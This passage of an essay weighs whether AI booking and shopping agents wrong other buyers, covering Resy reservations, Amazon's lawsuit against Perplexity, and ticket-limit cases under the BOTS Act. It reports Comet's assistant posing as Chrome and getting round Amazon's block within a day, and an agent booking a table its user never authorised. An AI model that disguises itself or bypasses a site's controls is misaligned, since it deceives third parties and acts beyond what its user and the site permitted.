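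Fortune (2024) reported that Resy's owner, American Express, gives holders of its most expensive cards exclusive tables at the best times and preferential alerts when tables open up. A restaurant may favour particular customers, so this need not be unjust. But it makes it harder for an ordinary user to argue that everyone on Resy was waiting for an equal turn until an agent intervened.

There is also probably no queue to cut into. When a restaurant releases its tables at noon, nobody has a place beforehand, and someone who opened the page at ten to twelve has no better claim than someone who opened it at twelve. The agent books faster than these people but doesn't take anyone's place. Returned tables are a little more like a queue, because diners can ask for an alert. But an alert only tells them that a table is free, and somebody else can still take it first.

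People sometimes defend real queues. The psychologist Stanley Milgram and three colleagues tested this in "Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines" (1986). Their assistants cut into 129 queues in New York, at railway ticket counters, betting shops and other places. Each intruder approached the gap between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and stepped in without waiting for an answer. Intruders left after a minute, or sooner if somebody challenged them. The researchers sent one or two intruders to each queue. In some queues they also placed one or two "buffers", assistants who stood directly behind the point of intrusion and did nothing.

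When one intruder cut in with no buffer, somebody objected in 54% of the queues. Two intruders raised this to 91%. With one intruder and two buffers, it fell to 5%. Most objections came from people behind the intruder, who had each lost a place. The people behind the buffers had lost a place too, but they nearly always kept quiet, perhaps because they felt it was up to the person directly behind the intruder to protest.

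The experiment measured what people protest, which is only indirect evidence of what is wrong. Silence in a queue doesn't show consent either, because people may stay quiet to avoid a quarrel. Still, the results suggest that queues rely on somebody being close enough to see the intruder and feel responsible for objecting. Diners on a booking site can't see who took the table or how, so only the site can enforce its rules.

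### Resale and empty tables

The investor's agent was fast and never tired. Some people who use bots also hold tables they may never use, usually to resell them. As early as 2014, a New York service called Killer Rezzy was booking free tables at restaurants that had no arrangement with it and selling them to diners, according to Fortune (2014). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) reports that a table at one of the most exclusive restaurants can now cost between $350 and $1,700 on the website Appointment Trader.

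New York State passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act to stop this trade, and it took effect in February 2025. The Act bars third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant. Resy supported the bill. Illinois, Louisiana and Philadelphia have similar laws, though The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that they do not prevent private deals, such as sales in Facebook groups. Appointment Trader planned to return to New York with an AI chat interface and to defend itself under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025)).

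The Act doesn't apply to a diner whose agent books a table for the diner's own dinner, because the diner isn't a reservation service and sells nothing. It is less clear whether the Act applies to the company that makes the agent. The Act's definition of a reservation service covers websites and apps that arrange bookings, and Jackson asked in October 2026 whether AI booking apps were legal in New York. But an assistant that carries out one customer's request arguably doesn't list, advertise, promote or sell any reservations. A service such as Spot, which according to ynet charges $15 to $50 a month to help customers get difficult tables, looks more likely to be covered.

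The Act makes the sale of a reservation legal if the restaurant agrees, so it treats the restaurant as the party whose interests need protecting. Some restaurateurs think the other diners have a grievance too. Mawn, a 28-seat Cambodian restaurant in Philadelphia, cancelled all eleven reservations of a woman who had tried to sell one on Facebook. Rachel Lorn, one of its owners, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she felt a responsibility to all the people who couldn't get in.

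Restaurants mainly complain about no-shows. Amy Zhou, who runs operations for the Cote steakhouses, says that bots book tables as soon as they are released and that the ones they can't resell stay empty. In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, she says that no-shows are normally 5 to 10% of a night's bookings but jumped to 25% in 2023. Resy, on a page that also promotes its security tools, says that the no-show rate for bots and brokers is four times the general rate. Four times Zhou's normal range would be 20 to 40%. That is consistent with her overall rate of 25% only if resellers held most of the tables at her restaurants, or if they left tables empty there much more often than elsewhere.

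These figures are of little use for judging a personal agent, because a reseller leaves a table empty when no buyer turns up, whereas a diner who sends an agent usually wants to eat. The evidence that agents cause empty tables in other ways is thin. Barmann reports the impression of one co-owner, Amanda Signorelli of the Golden Steer in New York, that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five when only two people are coming. Instinct booked a table that its user in Los Angeles had not authorised, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). People who book by hand are not very reliable either. In an OpenTable study that ynet cites, about 28% of Americans admitted to missing at least one reservation in the past year without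 cancelling.

### A human concierge

Rich diners had help with bookings long before AI agents existed. Celebrities pay Kimberley Coke to get them good tables at the best restaurants. Coke told The Guardian that she has personal relationships with the restaurants, whereas with an app they don't know who is coming or whether the guest will appear (Infostart, *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket*, 2026). A restaurant that deals with her knows what she does and can stop taking her calls if her clients let it down. By contrast, the AI agent Instinct doesn't identify itself as software to the sites it uses, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, which advertises a bot-detection product.

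The difference matters to the restaurant, but it may not help the diner who doesn't get a table. If a restaurant holds a table for a concierge's client, the table never appears on the booking page, and nobody else can get it, however fast they are. The same goes for tables that restaurants offer through Dorsia, a club whose members pay between $200 and $25,000 a year and also prepay a minimum for each booking (Valinsky, 2026, *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down*).

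Few people would say that the concierge's client wrongs everyone else who wanted that table. If the client does not wrong them, an agent's user does not wrong the others who wanted a table just by having an advantage they lack. Unlike the client, the investor lacked the restaurant's permission, so he may have wronged the restaurant or Resy, but this does not settle whether he wronged anyone else.

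### Being faster

Suppose an agent gets a table at noon purely because it is quicker than everyone else. On the rules account, this breaks Resy's ban on outside agents. But Resy's stated reasons for the ban are security and server load, and it welcomes bookings through ChatGPT and Claude, so it does not seem to think that software gives diners an unfair advantage. Resy has a complaint against the agent's user, but the diners who lost the table have one only if every rule of a contest protects the other contestants, which is hard to believe of a rule about server load.

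At first sight, the consent account also favours the winner, since diners can eat elsewhere and know that somebody may be faster. A loser could reply that Resy's ban entitled them to expect not to race an outside bot. Few diners have probably read the terms, but the reply is reasonable, and it shows that the loser did not accept losing in this way. However, Mill's argument is a good reason to doubt that the winner needed the loser's acceptance.

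Under the fair-play account, the only people who missed out on a table and have a claim are those who could have used an agent but held back because Resy forbids it. They have a claim only against a user who knew of the ban. The investor may not have known until Resy blocked him. If so, he has an excuse, but he could not use it a second time.

Being faster therefore doesn't in itself wrong the other diners. A lead of a few seconds at noon never showed that someone deserved or needed the table more, so a diner who loses that lead to a machine loses nothing they had a right to. But someone who knowingly uses a forbidden agent to get the lead wrongs the diners who obeyed the ban, though there are probably few of them.

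### Never tiring

Persistence takes more away from other diners than speed does, as the figures for returned tables show. A person who checks the page each evening has a modest chance of catching a cancellation, but an agent that checks 4,800 times a day can reduce that chance to almost nothing.

This also makes the method worse at finding the keenest diner, but a method can work badly without one competitor wronging another. If John and Millum are right that waiting does not matter in itself, people who reload the page by hand for a month do not earn the table. Their disappointment gives the restaurant a reason to choose a better method, but it does not show that the agent's user owed them the table.

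The consent account supports persistence less than it supports speed. A diner who checks by hand expects other people to do the same, but may never have imagined a rival that checks day and night. The doubt about whether a winner needs a rival's acceptance also applies here.

Persistence can wrong people in a way that speed doesn't, because every check uses some of the site's capacity, which all its visitors share, as they did at Priya's park. One agent hardly matters at Resy, since even 9,000 requests an hour is only 2.5 a second, which a large booking site should handle easily. On a small site with little spare capacity, the same agent could stop other people from booking, and its user would wrong them whether or not the site had a rule about bots.

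So a user who leaves an agent watching for a cancellation wrongs nobody if the site permits it and can handle the traffic. If the site forbids it, the user wrongs the people who obey the ban. The wrong is more serious than in the race at noon because the advantage is much larger.

Fingerprint suggests that sites with limited stock could stop agents from acting faster than a person. That would remove most of the advantage at noon, but an agent working at human speed could still watch all night. An ordered waiting list for returned tables would address constant watching better, because checking more often would not move anyone up the list. It would also create a real queue, so a person who got round it would be cutting in front of people who had places.

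### Holding tables one may not use

The third act is the worst for other diners. If a user's agent books four restaurants for the same Saturday and the user decides that afternoon where to eat, at least three other parties have lost a table to someone who didn't need it.

Resy's rules forbid some versions of this. In 2022, three finance workers in New York set alarms for release times and booked tables through several Resy accounts. They offered the tables free, first come, first served, to members of a Telegram group called #FreeRezy. The Hustle's *The rise and fall of #FreeRezy* reports that the three booked more than 1,000 tables in three months before Resy banned them under a term that limits the app to personal use. They sold nothing, and members presumably used many of the tables. But other people on Resy had lost tables to three men who were not going to eat at them, and only the private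 group's 700 or so members could then claim those tables.

Consent doesn't excuse holding several reservations. Diners accept that someone else may get a table first, but it would be strange to take this as agreement to lose it to someone who has three others and might leave it empty.

The restraint that the fair-play account requires is easy to identify here, though not in a race to click. Anyone can book four restaurants and choose between them later, which would often be convenient. People who book only the table they mean to use, and cancel when their plans change, give up that convenience, and the system works because enough people do this. Someone who holds spare tables relies on their restraint without showing the same restraint.

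The restaurant's permission would not fully settle the matter either. Prepayment, as at Dorsia, can compensate a restaurant for an empty table, but it doesn't compensate the people who wanted to sit there. They also have a stronger complaint than someone who loses a table to a faster diner, because the holder would have lost almost nothing by letting them have it.

Holding a table that one might not use therefore wrongs the person who would otherwise have had it, whether a bot, an agent or the user made the booking. An agent makes this wrong easier to commit, since it can book four tables with no more effort from its user than one, and it may book some that the user never asked for. A user who learns of a spare booking should cancel it at once, rather than ten minutes before dinner, so that other people have time to make plans to use the table.

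## Whom an agent wrongs by breaking a seller's ban: Amazon v. Perplexity

A diner who books through an agent that Resy forbids may owe something both to Resy and to the people who missed out on the table, and it is hard to consider those obligations separately. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is simpler because Perplexity's agent broke Amazon's rules to buy ordinary goods, and Amazon had plenty left for other buyers.

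### From a warning letter to the Ninth Circuit

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with a built-in assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm's review of cases about automated access to websites, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

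Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant shopping in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

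Kaba gave several reasons for the objection. Comet hid what it was, so Amazon could not monitor it. Comet might miss the best price, and it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Security researchers had reported that attackers could hijack it, which put customers' data at risk. Amazon was also spending money to trace and block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing a computer without authorization, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without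 Amazon's. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, traces this reasoning to an older dispute in which Power, a rival social network, needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended it on March 17 while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court reasoned that this cannot mean the assistant, which is a tool and not a person. Perplexity, as a company, is a person under the law, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The browser on the user's own computer did, so the court concluded that the user accessed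 Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent.

The decision was narrow. ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site. The court also left open claims under other laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Wu adds that many agents now run on their developers' computers rather than their users', so the same reasoning might give a different result for them. Meta's Muse, which browses from a cloud computer, is one of these agents.

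Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on September 10 (MediaPost (2026), *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). It then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading that court (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On December 1, Judge Chesney's court dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon go ahead with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Since the August ruling depended on which machine contacts Amazon, the law could treat the same purchase differently on a phone and on a laptop.

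### Bans and approved agents

Amazon could keep agents out without a court order. On September 20, 2026, people who sent Meta's agent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and that Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Meta had given no warning, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it seemed to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent could use people's passwords without seeing them.

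Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves at all times and to leave for good once Amazon has asked them to stop, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. Amazon also publishes a file of instructions for automated visitors, which it used in September to tell 99 named programs to stay off the whole site. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) explains that the file could not exclude Muse because Meta had not published a name that websites could recognise it by.

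eBay goes further and bans agents unless it has approved them. Its user agreement had long prohibited robots and "other automated means" of access without permission. The new version, which took effect in February 2026, specifically mentions "buy-for-me agents" and any system that tries to place orders without human review, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. eBay's stated aim, as Mingas (2026) describes it in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, is to preserve the buying experience of humans and stop uncontrolled bots from damaging that experience and eBay's revenue. OpenAI is among the companies whose agents have permission, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models*.

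Shopify, which runs online stores for other merchants, is more welcoming to agents. It requires a buy-for-me agent to have a human review the order, and it directs developers to use its own checkout technology (Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025)). Wu reports that Shopify has since opened "Agentic Storefronts", where agents can find products and pay for them. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases for Amazon's customers on other retailers' sites, so it does not oppose agents in general.

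### Wronging only the seller

Suppose a shopper uses Comet to buy a toaster on Amazon, which has forbidden Comet. The shopper accepted Amazon's conditions when opening the account, so if they know about the ban, they break a promise to Amazon by making the purchase. The wrong is minor, rather like smuggling sweets into a cinema that bans outside food. The cinema's rule may be greedy, but a customer who agreed to it and could have gone elsewhere has still broken their word.

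Many shoppers won't know that their agent is breaking a ban, because they haven't read the conditions and cannot see how the agent presents itself to a website. They have a good excuse, at least until the notice appears on the screen. *Search Engine Journal* points out that all of Amazon's complaints about Muse concern Meta's conduct, while the agreement that Amazon is enforcing binds the shopper. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used Comet, although its terms allow it to.

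Perplexity is more clearly at fault. If Kaba's account is accurate, the company promised in 2024 to keep its agents out and then sent one in under another browser's name. Legally, the customer was the one who "accessed" Amazon, but that makes no moral difference, because Perplexity wrote the software that concealed what the customer was using. Wu defends the disguise by arguing that it only helped Perplexity do what its users had asked. That is a reason not to treat it as hacking, but Applbaum's point about Roland applies here too, since deceiving a third party doesn't become acceptable just because a client wants the result.

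None of this wrongs other shoppers. Amazon has toasters for all of them, and if the assistant chooses a bad one, the person who sent it bears the loss. Amazon's permission would settle the matter, since no other customer would have grounds to object to the sale of a toaster if Amazon approved Comet.

### The same breach and 500 consoles

Suppose Amazon puts 500 limited-edition games consoles on sale at noon, and thousands of people want one. Sam knows that Amazon bans Comet but uses its assistant anyway, and the assistant gets the last console. Nadia was clicking by hand and would have got that console a second later. Sam has broken the same rule as the person who bought the toaster.

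Sam broke a rule, and Nadia would have a console if he had kept it, but those facts alone don't show that he wronged her. Suppose a runner reaches a race in time only because she parks in a space reserved for officials, and then she wins. The runner-up would have won if the winner had obeyed the sign, but he has no claim to the medal, because the sign was there for the officials and the race itself was fair.

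English judges reasoned similarly in *Gorris v Scott* (1874). The law required ships to carry livestock in pens. A shipowner ignored this, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard, which pens would have prevented. The customer sued and lost, because the rule was meant to stop animals from infecting one another, not to keep them from being washed overboard. A legal decision about compensation does not settle a moral question, but the principle seems right: breaking a rule wrongs the people it exists to protect, and others who lose by the breach need some further ground for complaint.

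A buyer-protecting rule, such as a limit of one console per person, is meant to preserve other buyers' chances. A seller-protecting rule serves the seller's own interest, such as keeping shoppers in front of advertisements. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the seller would still want the rule if there were enough for everyone. The console limit would then have little point. Amazon's ban on agents that don't identify themselves would have as much point as before, since it also covers goods that aren't scarce, such as toasters. Amazon's reasons for the ban concern security, costs and its relationship with its customers, and don't depend on which buyer gets a scarce item.

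The ban therefore mainly protects the seller. The shortage doesn't change what Sam owes Amazon, and it doesn't automatically give Nadia a complaint. A rule that a seller applies to every purchase for its own reasons is more like the parking sign than a rule of the contest.

A few of Sam's rivals do have a complaint, for the same reason as the diners who obeyed Resy's ban. Suppose Omar also has Comet and would have used it, but didn't because Amazon forbids it. He is like a runner who missed the start because he was looking for a legal parking space. That runner could reasonably resent the winner in a way that the runner-up could not.

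Omar still has a complaint against Sam, though a weaker one, even if he was only obeying Amazon and not cooperating with the other buyers. Whatever Amazon's reason for the ban, general obedience to it also lets customers compete without each having to get an agent, and Sam took advantage of that. Nadia has no such complaint because she wasn't holding back.

Suppose instead that Amazon bans all agents from this one sale and announces that the ban is meant to give everyone a similar chance. If Sam uses Comet in the same way, he wrongs Nadia as well as Amazon, because the rule exists to protect people in her position.

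Amazon's purpose can create a duty between two of its customers, Nadia and Sam, because the same rule binds them both. Each accepted a limit on what they could do to win, as part of an arrangement that limited the others too. When the restaurant manager promised Ana to look after her mother, the mother was only a beneficiary, and the promise alone gave her no claim. Amazon could not put things right by privately telling Sam that he could ignore the rule. Nadia would then have a complaint against Amazon, and she would still have one against Sam if he knew what the others had been told.

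The rule also changes the conclusion of the consent account. The seller had described the sale as free of agents, so Nadia accepted that she might lose to a faster person, but not to Comet. She might have said the same under the general ban, but only if she had read it as a promise about whom she would be competing against, which was not its purpose.

In American law, the seller has usually brought the suit, even when the goods were scarce. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software to grab seats for Hannah Montana concerts. He asks whether the reasoning in the Perplexity case implies that Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers instead. Either way, the fans who lost the seats would not have been parties to the case, although a ticket limit is among the clearest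 examples of a rule that protects buyers.

### Mixed, false and unread rules

eBay's ban seems to have both kinds of purpose, since eBay wants to protect its revenue and its human buyers. Many things on eBay are also one of a kind, so a shortage is common there. It would be too simple to give rival buyers a complaint about every breach, or about none. A better approach is to ask which purpose a particular breach defeats. If an agent searches the site without permission but its user reviews the order and clicks the button, eBay may lose some control or advertising income, but the other buyers face much the same competition as before. If the agent spots a rare camera and buys it without waking its owner, it defeats whatever protection the rule gave to people shopping by hand.

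The exception for approved agents makes this protection look weaker. An approved agent could take the camera from a human buyer as easily as a banned one could, unless eBay makes it wait for human review. If eBay let its partners' agents buy instantly and banned only the rest, it would be hard to believe that the ban was meant to protect human buyers.

Perplexity accuses Amazon of hiding the real purpose of its ban. Amazon has a $56 billion advertising business, according to *Modern Retail*. Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Perplexity's lawyers remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements. Amazon's lawyers replied that the company was not worried about customers missing advertising, but that its reputation would suffer if they missed cheaper products, faster delivery and recommendations.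 The two motives are hard to separate, since a page that helps a customer find a cheaper product can also carry advertising.

In the dispute over ordinary goods, a false reason for the ban would mostly affect what customers owe Amazon. A promise binds less, and perhaps not at all, if the other side obtained it by lying about something important. But suppose Amazon bans agents from the console sale, says this is to give everyone a fair chance, and privately cares only about advertising. If Sam finds out, he might feel free to ignore Amazon, but Nadia has done nothing to release him from his obligation to her. She and the other buyers have relied on the announced rule, which does keep the sale free of agents. Similarly, if a school bans phones from an exam because the headteacher hates the noise, a pupil who cheats with a phone still wrongs the other pupils.

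The case would be different if Amazon let its own agent buy the consoles while excluding everyone else's. The ban would then protect Nadia only from agents that Amazon does not own. Her main complaint would be against Amazon, for misleading her about the contest. Her complaint against Sam would be much weaker, because he beat her with a tool like one that Amazon allowed.

In most sales, buyers have never read the rules, but a rule can still protect them. An executor who steals money that a will left to a distant cousin wrongs the cousin, even if the cousin never learns of the will. Similarly, Nadia may have a complaint if someone breaches a per-person limit that she never noticed. The limit bound her too, and Amazon could have cancelled her order if she had exceeded it.

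Her ignorance matters more when the rule protects only the seller. Rivals then have a complaint only if they held back because of the rule, which they can't have done without knowing about it. If hardly anyone reads Amazon's section on agents, there may be very few rivals like Omar. A prominent notice at the start of a sale would create more of them, and users could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

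### Does a right to buy include buying by agent?

So far we have assumed that Amazon's ban binds those who accept it. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that sellers should not be free to impose such bans. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends a principle of delegation, under which anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent that acts on their behalf, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent.

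They mainly argue that an agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the user's. They compare it to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Blocking that person would block the patient's authority. They also compare an agent to a web browser. A site should not turn customers away for their choice of browser, and an agent is just another way of using the site.

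A seller might reply that it can forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends, so it should also be able to forbid lending them to software. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows an account gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for. An AI agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer, so the seller loses no sale.

Delegation has limits under another of their principles, proportional restriction. A seller may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, for which it has evidence from past incidents or from safety tests. They take the test from constitutional law:

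1. The restriction must be well suited to achieving its aim.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. The costs of the restriction must not outweigh its benefits.

Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as possible grounds for a ban. They reject protecting a company's competitive position or making it harder for customers to leave. They also doubt that protecting advertising income is sufficient, since the law already lets people use ad blockers.

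Amazon's ban on Comet does moderately well on this test. Reports that attackers could hijack the assistant are evidence of a concrete risk, and blocking it is an effective response. But Amazon might address the same risk by admitting only agents that pass a security check. The complaint that Comet misses good offers is weaker, because the customer who sends the agent is the one who loses those offers and can decide whether the time saved is worth it. Perplexity's conduct falls short too. Pattison and colleagues also require agents to identify themselves, so they could not defend an assistant that passed itself off as Chrome.

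The case for the seller starts from ownership. A shop may close on Sundays, refuse cheques or insist that customers collect goods in person, and customers who dislike this can shop elsewhere. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared agents to food-delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and Goldman asks why the law should not support them. But he also expects website owners to claim more control than they need, and he worries about a web in which people must check every site's terms before visiting it.

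The more easily buyers can do without a seller, the more freedom it should probably have. A small shop that wants to deal only with humans does little harm, even if its reasons are poor. A seller that controls most of a market, or is the only source of something people need, must have stronger reasons for a ban. Even if such a ban seems disproportionate, it doesn't follow that each user may ignore it. Pattison and colleagues propose new legislation and consumer-protection enforcement, which would change the rules openly and for everyone, whereas a user who secretly ignores the ban during a shortage exempts only themselves.

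The shortage also creates a difficulty for the delegation principle. Each buyer is entitled only to try for one of the 500 consoles on the terms of the sale. How a customer orders a toaster makes no difference to anyone else, so the comparison with browsers works well there. But when buyers race for a console, how they order decides who gets one. An agent that clicks in a fraction of a second improves its user's chance and worsens everyone else's, so in this respect the comparison with browsers is weaker.

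Pattison and colleagues allow for this. They note that agents can do things no human could, but that developers can also restrict them to what their users would be able and entitled to do. They hold that an agent should be subject to the limits that would constrain its user. They seem to mean limits such as the user's permissions, but the idea could be extended to speed. In the console sale, an agent that worked at a human pace would then be covered, but not one that reloaded the page several times a second.

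Fairness between buyers is not on their list of legitimate grounds for restricting agents, but it could easily be added. A ban on agents during a race for scarce stock has a concrete aim and would help to achieve it. The second part of the test is harder to pass, because the seller could often hold a lottery instead, which is less restrictive. In a lottery with one entry per person, an agent that fills in the form gives its user no better odds, so fairness is no reason to forbid it.

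That choice is hardest on people who cannot compete by hand. Someone with severe arthritis may be able to use a website only slowly and painfully, and an agent could give them roughly the same chance as other buyers. The comparison with a patient's representative is strongest here. A seller that bans agents to protect buyers' chances has reason to make an exception for such a person. If the agent works at an ordinary pace under that exception, rivals who lose to it have no complaint.

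## Purchase limits and multiple accounts: the Key Investment Group case

A limit on how many tickets each person may buy is a rule that protects buyers, and a US federal law supports such limits. In August 2025 the government sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under that law. The broker replied that Ticketmaster, which sold it the tickets, had known about its practices for years and allowed them. If that is true, Ticketmaster has little ground to complain, but the fans who missed out may still have one.

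### The BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. The Act forbids anyone to circumvent the technology that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or online buying rules. It also forbids anyone to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar public events in venues that hold more than 200 people, so it would not have helped the diners who wanted a table at 4 Charles.

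The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces the Act but rarely did so at first. In 2021 it brought three cases accusing brokers of using automated software and hundreds of fictitious accounts, and settled the cases for $3.7 million in penalties. It brought no more until after March 2025, when an executive order required it to enforce the Act rigorously.

The FTC has been much busier since then. In July 2026 it settled with Elite Events, a broker that had allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six. The penalty was $10.7 million, but the firm and its owners will pay only $300,000 because they cannot afford the rest. In October the agency sued REPS & Company, which it accuses of buying more than 18.5 million tickets since 2022, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase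 limits*.

### 273 tickets through 49 accounts

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Key Investment Group and its affiliates bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster between November 2022 and the end of 2023. They paid nearly $57 million and resold some of the tickets for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert in March 2023, they allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, although the tour had a six-ticket limit.

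With a limit of six tickets per buyer, 273 tickets would have served at least 46 buyers. If the company counts as one buyer, it was entitled to six, and the other 267 would have served at least 45 more people. Many fans want only two tickets, and at two each the 267 would have been enough for 133 buyers.

These are numbers of buyers, not concertgoers. The company resold the tickets, so about as many people probably saw the concert as would have otherwise. But they were partly different people, and they paid more. Nobody can tell which fans would otherwise have bought the tickets at the original price, and some of the tickets might have gone to other brokers.

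According to the FTC, the company did this by posing as thousands of separate buyers. It allegedly controlled more than 13,000 accounts, some in invented names and others bought or borrowed from real people, and hid the connections between them.

### The company's defences

Key Investment Group sued the FTC first, in July 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025), the company says that it uses people, not bots, and that Congress meant the Act to stop bots. It quotes several of the Act's supporters, including Jeffrey Seller, a producer of the musical *Hamilton*, who told a Senate hearing in 2016 that "bots are computerized cheaters".

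This defence would matter more if the complaint were about speed, because an employee typing by hand is no faster than a fan. But an employee who buys under 49 names can take as many tickets as a program that does the same, and the fans who miss out are no better off because a human typed in the names. Elite Events and REPS also allegedly relied on large numbers of human workers.

The company also says it does not exceed posted limits. It gave the FTC an analysis by a consulting firm, Cornerstone Research, which found that it had complied in at least 98% of cases. Yet it openly uses multiple accounts, as it says all legitimate resellers do. The two statements are consistent if a limit applies separately to each account, or to each employee who buys.

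On that reading, the Taylor Swift purchase could have been within the limit, because 49 accounts with six tickets each could buy 294. The alleged purchase for a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four would still have exceeded it. The company allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets, when four per account would have allowed only 1,108.

Ticketmaster's posted policy also contradicted the per-account reading, because it required each account to belong to a different individual and prohibited people from using several accounts to get round a limit. Counting by employee is more plausible, since 49 employees are 49 individuals, and each could fairly buy six tickets to use with friends. But when they all buy for their employer, one reseller ends up with all the tickets they bought. If the policy's wording allowed this, it was a loophole, because the limit was meant to spread tickets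 among more buyers.

The company's last defence is that Ticketmaster had known about its conduct, and approved of it, since at least 2018. Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) bases this on material that the FTC itself attached to its complaint, including an internal Ticketmaster slide from 2018 that lists five brokers with 6,345 accounts between them, about half of which belonged to Key Investment Group. The slide shows that Ticketmaster knew about the accounts, but it doesn't by itself show approval, because it was about possible ways to deal with brokers who broke the rule against fictitious accounts.

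Judge George Russell allowed the FTC's case to continue on April 29, 2026. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026), he pointed out that the Act applies to "any person" and never mentions bots outside its title. He also held that the Act applies no matter how weakly a seller enforces its policies. He left for later the factual question of whether Ticketmaster had condoned or encouraged the purchases. A judge has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Key Investment Group did what the FTC says.

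In June the judge dismissed the company's own lawsuit because the company could raise the same constitutional arguments in its defence against the FTC (Koenig (2026), in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*).

### The case against Ticketmaster

A month after suing the broker, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They allege that a senior executive admitted in an email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" when brokers exceed ticket limits. In 2021 Ticketmaster allegedly decided against an identity check because it was "too effective". It also offered brokers software that gathered tickets from many accounts into one place for resale.

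Ticketmaster had a financial reason to tolerate the brokers because it earns one fee when it first sells a ticket and another when someone resells the ticket on its site. The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) cites an internal estimate that stopping brokers from evading its controls would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

This suit relies on the BOTS Act's ban on selling tickets that someone else obtained illegally. It also accuses Ticketmaster of deceiving artists and fans by claiming to impose strict limits. On September 28, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss it, finding it plausible that Ticketmaster had not enforced its own policies (Atkins (2026), in *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*).

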